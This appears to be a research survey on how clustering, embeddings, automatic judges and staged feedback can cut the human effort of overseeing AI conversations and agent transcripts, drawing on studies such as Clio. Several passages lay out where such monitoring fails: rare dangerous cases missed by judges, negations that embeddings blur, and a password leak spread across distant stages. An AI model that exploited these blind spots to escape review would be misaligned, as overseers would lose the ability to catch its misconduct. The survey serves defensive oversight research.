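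Image clustering provides the clearest evidence on scale, because researchers have run similar methods on data sets with 10 to several thousand classes. They usually match each cluster with one class and measure accuracy as the share of images that end up in the right class. At 70% accuracy, a person who named every cluster once would label 70% of the images correctly.

Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, reported the best results up to then on ten data sets. Their program learns 50 clusterings in which close neighbors tend to share a cluster, then combines them into one. Adaloglou, Senft and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K*, tested deep clustering methods on subsets of the larger ImageNet-21K collection. They also trained a simple classifier on the same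 image embeddings using the true labels, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from the embeddings and the classes.

| Images | Classes | Clustering | Classifier trained with labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.3% | | Baydar and Akbas |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 89% | | Baydar and Akbas |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 70.4% | | Baydar and Akbas |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 69.8% | 82.9% | Adaloglou and colleagues |
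| ImageNet-21K, classes of medium size | 2,113 | 36.7% | 68.5% | Adaloglou and colleagues |
| ImageNet-21K, most specific classes | 7,353 | 27–28% (k-means) | 56.9% | Adaloglou and colleagues |

Clustering accuracy falls steeply as the number of classes grows. Part of the drop between 1,000 and 2,113 classes may come from a change of embedding model. The classes also became harder for the trained classifier, but clustering fell from 84% of that classifier's accuracy to 54%. At an error rate of 30%, 1,000 verdicts on the full ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images would produce about 380,000 wrong labels.

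These figures are too pessimistic for an overseer who needs only a few kinds of verdict. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", so a cluster that mixes them counts as partly wrong, even though it would be pure if the overseer only needed to know whether a picture shows a computer. Adaloglou and colleagues found that a method's second and later choices of cluster for an image often matched a broader class or another object in the picture, so some apparent errors are reasonable groupings. These tests don't measure how often items that deserve different verdicts share a cluster, which is what matters for oversight.

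They are also too optimistic because the programs knew the correct number of classes, which an overseer usually doesn't. *SiamMM* (2025) suggests that an overseer may not always need to know it, since the method merges clusters during training and ended with close to the true number of classes on TinyImageNet. An overseer can also use more clusters than there are verdicts, as Dasgupta and Hsu did with 50 clusters for 10 digits. This usually makes the clusters purer, but each extra cluster needs its own checks.

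Better use of neighbors can recover some accuracy. Baydar and Akbas noticed that the closer two images are, the more likely they are to share a label. Earlier programs used a fixed number of neighbors per image, while theirs used every neighbor within a set distance, with a minimum number per image. In one series of tests, this change alone raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. The gain depended on an embedding in which short distances predicted shared labels.

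### Two cases from reinforcement learning

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested feedback on clusters against five other kinds, including ratings, pairwise comparisons and demonstrations, in ten simulated environments. They grouped state-action pairs with k-means. A program labeled each group with the average true reward of its members and attached that label to their average state and action. This feedback, along with comparisons between two clusters, generally trained the best agents, though demonstrations did better in the swimmer environment. It was also less sensitive to label errors than ratings or pairwise comparisons.

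This is good evidence that averaging over similar states can preserve what a reward model needs. It doesn't show that clustering saves effort, because Metz and colleagues used 10,000 clusters, as many as the segments they used for other kinds of feedback. At five seconds each, a person would need about 14 hours to judge them. The labels also came from the true reward, whereas a person would have to estimate each cluster's average, which people found difficult in a study by Zhang and colleagues. Part of the advantage may have come from the form of the labels, since a cluster's label gave the reward for a single step while a rating covered as many as 50.

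The study also found that an agent's performance was only weakly related to how closely its reward model matched the true reward. In one environment, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that matched the true reward poorly. Purity is therefore an incomplete measure of success when the aim is to train an agent, though it is still the right measure when the verdict itself determines what the agent may do.

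*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses clusters to decide which states to ask a person about. The robot is given its task but no information about side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The program clusters the robot's states by their features and asks about at least one state from every cluster. It then asks more often in clusters where earlier answers differed most from its predictions. It also chooses the form of each question, such as asking for approval or for a correction, by weighing how informative the answer would be against how much effort it takes to answer. A classifier trained on the answers predicts side effects in all the other states.

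The clusters here only ensure that the questions cover every kind of state. Nobody gives a whole cluster one verdict, so an impure cluster does less harm. In four simulated environments, the method caused about as many side effects as the alternatives, or fewer. One alternative was a version that chose states at random. In three of the environments the answers came from a program, and in the fourth, the Atari game Freeway, they came from recordings of people's play and eye movements. Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that all the answers were accurate.

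The test used only two to five clusters. Using more clusters generally helped, but three of the environments had only a handful of distinct kinds of state. In the navigation task, the ground could be concrete, grass or grass with a puddle, so a fourth cluster would have been empty. These features also determined the side effects, so the clusters could match the right verdicts almost by design. With 20 yes-or-no features, there could be up to about a million kinds of state, and asking about each one would again be impractical.

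### Checking, splitting and stopping

An overseer can combine these ideas by starting with a tree of clusters built before anyone gives a verdict. The overseer picks a level of the tree with a manageable number of regions and judges randomly chosen members of each, not just the most central ones. If about $3/\varepsilon$ members all deserve the same verdict, the overseer can be 95% confident that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the region deserves a different one. That takes 60 checks for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 300 for $\varepsilon = 1\%$. Ranking requires less purity, so 30 checks per region ($\varepsilon = 10\%$) may be enough.

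These checks limit how many regions are worth having. With $n$ items and $K$ regions, checking costs less than judging every item only if

$$K<\frac{\varepsilon n}{3}.$$

For 10,000 responses, the limit is about 170 regions at a tolerance of 5% and 33 at a tolerance of 1%. For a million responses, the limits are about 17,000 and 3,300. If the regions were cells with four intervals per axis, a million responses would be enough for seven dimensions at 5% and five at 1%.

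If the checks turn up exceptions, the overseer looks at how they are divided between the region's two branches. Suppose 12 of 60 checked members are exceptions and 11 of them are in the same branch. The split has separated most of them, and the other branch may soon qualify as pure. If each branch has six, the split hasn't helped. The overseer can then look one level further down, try a different embedding or look for a simple rule that separates the exceptions. The 60 judgments remain valid for the branches, so each branch needs only enough new ones to bring its total to 60.

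When a verdict is hard to put into words, the overseer can instead ask whether two items belong together. Vitale, Rajagopalan and Gentile (2019), in *Flattening a Hierarchical Clustering through Active Learning*, study how many such questions it takes to find where to cut a cluster tree. They fully characterize this number when some cut matches the answers perfectly, and give weaker guarantees when none does.

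For example, an overseer might divide 10,000 responses into 20 regions of 500, with a tolerance of 5%. The first round of checks takes 1,200 judgments. If 15 regions pass, the overseer splits the other five into ten halves of 250 and makes about 30 new checks in each, or 300 in total. If five halves pass, the overseer reads the remaining 190 responses in each of the other five, which takes 950 more judgments. The total is 2,450, about a quarter of the number needed to judge every response. Up to about 440 wrong verdicts could remain in the regions and halves that passed. If only five of the 20 regions and five of the resulting 30 halves pass, the total rises to 6,850, which eliminates most of the saving.

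With this many regions, one that is slightly too impure may also pass its checks by luck. The overseer can guard against this by requiring more checks in smaller regions, as PLAL does.

Splitting should stop when checking the two branches would take as much work as reading the rest of the region. At a tolerance of 5%, this happens when a mixed region has fewer than about 120 members, because each half would have at most 60 members and need about 60 checks. At a tolerance of 1%, the limit is about 600 members. A larger region should also go to individual review if repeated splits leave the share of exceptions unchanged in both branches, since further checks would confirm only that the region is mixed.

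## Applying the method to language-model behavior

AI companies already sort their models' conversations into regions, mainly to learn what people use the models for. They usually use the regions to decide where staff should look, and still reach verdicts by judging individual cases. They are cautious largely because embeddings can miss the detail that a verdict depends on, models can behave differently on almost identical inputs, and the worst behavior may be very rare.

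### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations too numerous and too private for people to read. A language model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what its overall topic is. The system embeds these one-sentence answers and groups them with k-means. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then reads a sample of answers from each cluster, writes a title and short description for each cluster, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a flat map.

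Clio embeds the answer to a question about each conversation, rather than the conversation itself, so the choice of question determines which conversations are close together. Two requests for tax advice will be close together if the question is about topic, but may be far apart if it is about the user's prompting style. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well even though the types of conversation form a continuum without clear gaps. The lack of gaps matters less for surveying topics than it would for assigning a verdict such as "safe".

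"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81, including $45 for the model to read them. With 100 conversations per cluster, a run produces 1,000 clusters. If people checked 60 members of each, enough to show that exceptions make up less than about 5%, they would have to read 60,000 conversations. Anthropic's safety staff instead pick out suspicious clusters and review conversations from those. They don't take automatic action against users based on a cluster alone.

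Grouping can also reveal problems that nobody would notice in a single conversation. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

### What Clio's accuracy figures measure

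Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand and then tested the whole system on artificial conversations whose topics they knew.

| Test | Ordinary conversations | Harmful or flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary reflects the conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster title fits its contents | 99% | 96% |
| Title of a higher-level category fits its contents | 95% | 99% |
| Artificial conversation ends up in the right broad category | 94% | 84% |

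About 3% of conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The last row covers nearly 20,000 conversations of each kind, in 15 languages, and random guessing would have scored about 5%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the lower score on harmful topics to the test itself, because Claude was reluctant to write convincing examples and some categories overlapped.

These results are good for sorting by topic, but overseers often judge something other than topic. Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 31% of the conversations in a cluster about fictional roleplay with sensitive themes. An overseer can't tell from the cluster's title whether the classifiers missed many violations or the cluster mixed acceptable and unacceptable stories.

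Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside research groups each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. The groups wrote their own questions but never saw the conversations. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The groups first tested their questions on a public data set, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations.

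The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. Cluster titles then tend to exaggerate, so a correct answer given without hedging may be labeled "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and about 10% of conversations cover several topics but get only one description. The published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topic, because the original study did not validate questions about the model's behavior. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains.

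Other systems change particular parts of this design. *Urania* (2025), for example, adds formal privacy guarantees to a similar pipeline.

### From conversations to agent transcripts

An agent's transcript is much longer than a typical conversation. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers read 900 transcripts by hand, most of them tens of thousands of tokens long. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) required about 100 person-hours for a first list of nine kinds of failure by coding agents.

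Clustering can speed up this stage. *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on biology research, clustered written descriptions of failed attempts. It found 15 clusters containing 54% of the failed attempts, and set aside three that described no failure by the agents. The other 46% belonged to no cluster, so an overseer who judged only the clusters would have missed them.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of models that work in pairs, used clusters only to decide what to look for. A language model described 700 failures without a list of possible causes, and clustering produced 16 themes. The researchers condensed these into four questions, which a model then answered separately for each run. They compared the model's answers with those of three experts.

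*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) also uses language models to derive named kinds of failure from an agent system's own transcripts. The method accepts a list only if four model annotators apply it consistently to transcripts that were not used to write it. On transcripts labeled by experts, the resulting categories agreed with the experts better than a list that people had written for that data set (0.682 against 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But lists for six different fields shared only 14% of their categories on average, so an overseer would need a new list for each kind of work.

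In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) clusters single steps of agent runs instead of whole runs. A step is one message, tool call or result. This makes it possible to spot a wasteful action that agents repeat in thousands of otherwise different runs. Dar warns that long blocks of code in a step can obscure the property of interest, and that old clusters may no longer suit an agent whose behavior has changed. In the simplest version of the method, every new step joins the nearest existing cluster, even if it is a new kind of action.

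### When similar text deserves different verdicts

Negation clearly tests whether embeddings capture a small but decisive detail. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence in each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao checked whether leading open embedding models placed the first sentence closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair.

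When people rated the two sentences as very different (0 to 0.2), the negation was closer 99% of the time. When they rated them as roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), it was closer 52% of the time. Even for near-paraphrases (0.8 to 1), it was closer about 23% of the time. A region broad enough to include roughly equivalent answers will therefore often include their opposites. "The user approved the deletion" and "The user did not approve the deletion" could easily fall in the same region, although only the first describes acceptable behavior.

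The embedding may still contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that embed images and text together, and found that adding "not" shifted the text's vector by about 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The usual similarity score made poor use of this shift. If the same is true of text-only models, a classifier that tests for that direction could detect a negation that clustering misses.

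Telling an embedding model what to focus on doesn't always work. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to cluster 1,000 solutions to school math problems by style of reasoning. They told one model to focus on reasoning style, but it still grouped the solutions by subject, such as money, time or counting objects, as an ordinary embedding did.

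A single action in a long run is even easier to lose, since it contributes only 0.2% to an average over 500 steps. A written summary can also omit it. Clio's summaries were least reliable for long conversations with several topics, where they sometimes left out part of what the user asked for. Clustering single steps, as Dar does, keeps the action visible but separates it from its context. Whether an agent was allowed to delete a file may depend on a message 300 steps earlier.

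### When similar inputs lead to different behavior

An overseer may also want to judge a group of inputs in advance, for example by deciding that a model can be trusted to count objects in photographs. This works only if the model behaves consistently across the group. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of easy tasks. Each family had four prompts that required the same skill and differed only in details such as names, order or layout.

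The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would be right on all 16 tries, four for each of the four prompts in a family. The same five models averaged 86%.

If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only $0.97^{16}=61\%$ of the time. The actual figure is higher because failures recur on the same prompts, though they don't reliably extend to the variants. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a given prompt correctly all four times in 93.8% of cases. If success on one prompt were independent of success on the others, the model would get a whole family right $0.938^4=77.4\%$ of the time. It did so 80.5% of the time, only slightly more often.

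Checking a few neighboring prompts is therefore a weak test of the rest. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four prompts and answered the other three correctly every time. Dividing a region into smaller groups of similar prompts would not isolate many of these failures. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three prompts produced 11 in total. One model's known failures may therefore predict another model's failures better than similarity between prompts does.

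These figures probably overstate how inconsistent models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed while they were building the test. Also, 58% of the prompts include images, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models got all 16 tries right for 83% to 97% of families.

The problem is smaller when people judge behavior that has already occurred, because they can then give a wrong answer its own verdict if the embedding separates it from the right ones.

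### When the bad case is rare

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous. The chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one is

$$1-0.9999^{50}\approx0.5\%.$$

A reviewer would need to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 1 of every 10,000, since $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.9999\approx 29{,}956$. If each conversation is 75 words long, this would take 150 hours. A 20,000-token agent transcript takes about an hour to read, so 30,000 of them would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

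Sorting the conversations into regions first helps only if the dangerous ones stand out as a group. Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations are dangerous and all ten fall into the same cluster of 100. The other 90 members are harmless, and a cluster title based on a sample will probably describe them. An overseer who reads 30 random members of every cluster has a 98% chance of finding at least one dangerous conversation, but with 1,000 clusters, that again means reading 30,000 conversations. To save time, the overseer needs some reason to look in the right cluster.

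The coordinated spam was easier to find because it formed a large cluster of its own. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

### Grouping by features that matter to the verdict

One response to these problems is to change what counts as similar. Cao does this by giving more weight to the coordinates that respond to negation. For each coordinate $k$, a program calculates how much it adds to a text's similarity with a paraphrase, minus how much it adds to the similarity with a negation. If $\bar v_k$ is the average difference over many examples, rescaled so that the largest is 1, the coordinate's weight is

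$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}.$$

With $a=0$, all coordinates count equally. A larger $a$ makes negation more important and topic less so. Cao reports significant improvements without retraining the embedding model, and the original embedding remains available for other tasks. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains models on artificial examples, which also improves their handling of negation. Both approaches need examples of the particular detail, so negated sentences won't teach a program to notice a misplaced decimal point.

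Jiang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a mention of dogs. The researchers pass each text through a "reader" model and record the highest value that each of 65,536 features reaches on any token. Because they record the maximum instead of the average, a brief unusual passage can still register in a long text.

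An overseer can then keep only the features relevant to the question. For the math solutions, Jiang and colleagues kept 500 features whose labels resembled "step by step reasoning". The clusters separated solutions that used words such as "first" and "then" from those that explained each step with "so" or "since". But these clusters were harder to tell apart. Given only the cluster descriptions, a language model assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the right cluster, compared with 42% to 98% for ordinary embeddings.

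These features can also distinguish a text that displays a behavior from one that discusses it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned one that repeated itself. An overseer looking for deception would need the same distinction to find deceptive answers rather than conversations about deception.

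Finding differences between data sets this way cost between a half and an eighth as much as having a language model do all the work, though it takes more computation than ordinary embeddings. The method works only for concepts that the autoencoder has learned. Of the 65,536 features, 61,521 had labels, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that some may be missing because the company that supplied them had removed many harmful ones, which an overseer may need. The software also limited texts to 2,048 tokens, so a long agent transcript would have to be split.

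Better features make it more likely that members of a region deserve the same verdict, but they don't make a model more consistent on untested inputs, and the overseer still has to know which features to choose.

### Reading the unusual members

Rare behavior may be easier to find if people read the conversations that differ most from the rest. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous overall, and the most unusual 1% contain half of the dangerous ones, then one in 200 of the unusual conversations is dangerous. A person would need to read about 600 of these for a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one, compared with about 30,000 conversations chosen at random.

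A program can rank conversations by their distance from the center of their cluster with little computation. But how much this helps depends on how many of the dangerous cases are unusual in the embedding, and in this example the half of those cases outside the top 1% remain as hard to find as before. The overseer still needs a random sample to measure how common a problem is in the whole region.

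Unusual combinations of features may be more useful than distance for finding rare behavior. Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the combinations by looking for features with unrelated labels that appeared together more often than expected. A language model given the same texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. This is encouraging for finding rare behavior that follows a pattern, though the odd texts made up one in 100, which is far more common than behavior that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

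### Scoring every transcript

Automatic scoring avoids regions by having a model judge every transcript and sending only the suspicious ones to people. Keyword searches aren't enough, because they can't reliably detect behavior such as the partial refusals by agents described in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). Language models can judge subtler properties. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used one to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 coding transcripts.

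Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude to rate the safety concern raised by each of 200 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's. Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of these conversations, which probably made the ranking easier than it would be in ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless.

The rarity of dangerous cases affects scoring too. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, it flags 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. People have to read about 112 flagged conversations for each dangerous one they find, compared with an average of 10,000 if they read at random. But at three minutes per conversation, reading all the flagged conversations would still take about 500 hours.

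Having a model read a million short conversations costs about $450 at the prices Tamkin and colleagues paid for summaries. Agent transcripts 20 times as long would cost roughly $9,000, and using a more capable judge could cost more. That is still far cheaper than paying people to read everything.

Regions can help people work through the flagged cases. Tamkin and colleagues compared two automatic scores cluster by cluster and found that the safety classifiers often flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Correcting the classifier for such a group can remove thousands of false alarms at once. Dismissing the whole group unchecked would be riskier, because the group might contain a few of the 90 real cases.

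The ten dangerous conversations that the judge missed are harder to find because they are spread among about 990,000 unflagged ones. Someone reading these at random would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A modest sample is therefore enough to measure the judge's false alarms but not its rare misses.

Judges also disagree with one another. Kelly and colleagues had two models label the causes of about 1,500 failures, and the models chose the same cause 84% of the time. One judged 40% of the answers to be near misses, and the other judged 32% to be. Differences of this size are acceptable in a survey of common errors, but too large for determining whether a behavior occurs once in 10,000 conversations or twice.

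Scoring handles inconsistent behavior better than regions do, because a model that succeeds on one prompt and fails on a similar one gets a separate score for each. But the judge can be inconsistent in the same way. Running it several times exposes only its random errors and takes several times as much compute.

### Judging a long output in parts

A person or a judge model may be unable to assess a very long output as a whole. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where people can give reliable feedback only on short pieces. They divide a task into $H_h$ stages of $H_l$ steps each. A high-level policy sets a goal for each stage, and a low-level policy tries to reach it. In an essay, the goals are the arguments in the outline, and the low-level policy writes the paragraphs. A run of 10,000 steps could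 become 100 stages of 100 steps, so nobody has to judge more than 100 steps at once.

Scoring each stage separately could reward a policy that does well in one stage but leaves the next in a bad position, like a paragraph that reads well but never makes its argument. Yan and Lipton therefore add a large bonus for ending the stage at its goal. With this bonus, they prove a limit on the total regret, which is the reward lost during training compared with the best policy that reaches its goals. If people give numerical scores, the limit is

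$$\tilde O\!\left(\sum_c\Big[R_c(N_c)+H_hH_l\sqrt{N_c}\Big]\right),$$

where $c$ runs over the different kinds of stage, $N_c$ is how often stages of kind $c$ occur in training, and $R_c(N_c)$ limits the regret from learning that kind of stage alone. The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The losses from different kinds of stage add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning algorithm, total regret grows only like the square root of the number of training runs, so the average loss per run shrinks toward zero.

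This makes feedback on long outputs possible, but it doesn't by itself reduce how much a person has to read. In Yan and Lipton's algorithm, a person scores every stage of every training run, so 100 stages of 100 steps still means reading 10,000 steps. Stages that work the same way reduce the reading, because they count as one kind in the theorem and feedback on one helps with all of them. But someone has to know which stages those are, and grouping them by an embedding would again risk confusing stages that look similar but should be judged differently.

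Comparisons take less effort to give than scores, but they may not be enough at the level of stages. Yan and Lipton show that people may then also have to compare high-level plans, considering how well the current low-level policies can carry them out. They study two kinds of high-level feedback, and the kind that demands more thought from people needs fewer examples.

The theory also assumes that suitable goals are known and that a policy can always reach them. This is plausible for an essay with an outline, but less so for an agent that has to discover what the task involves. And it assumes that people can score a short stage reliably. If an agent copies a password in one stage and posts it publicly 50 stages later, a person who sees only the later stage may mistake the password for harmless text.
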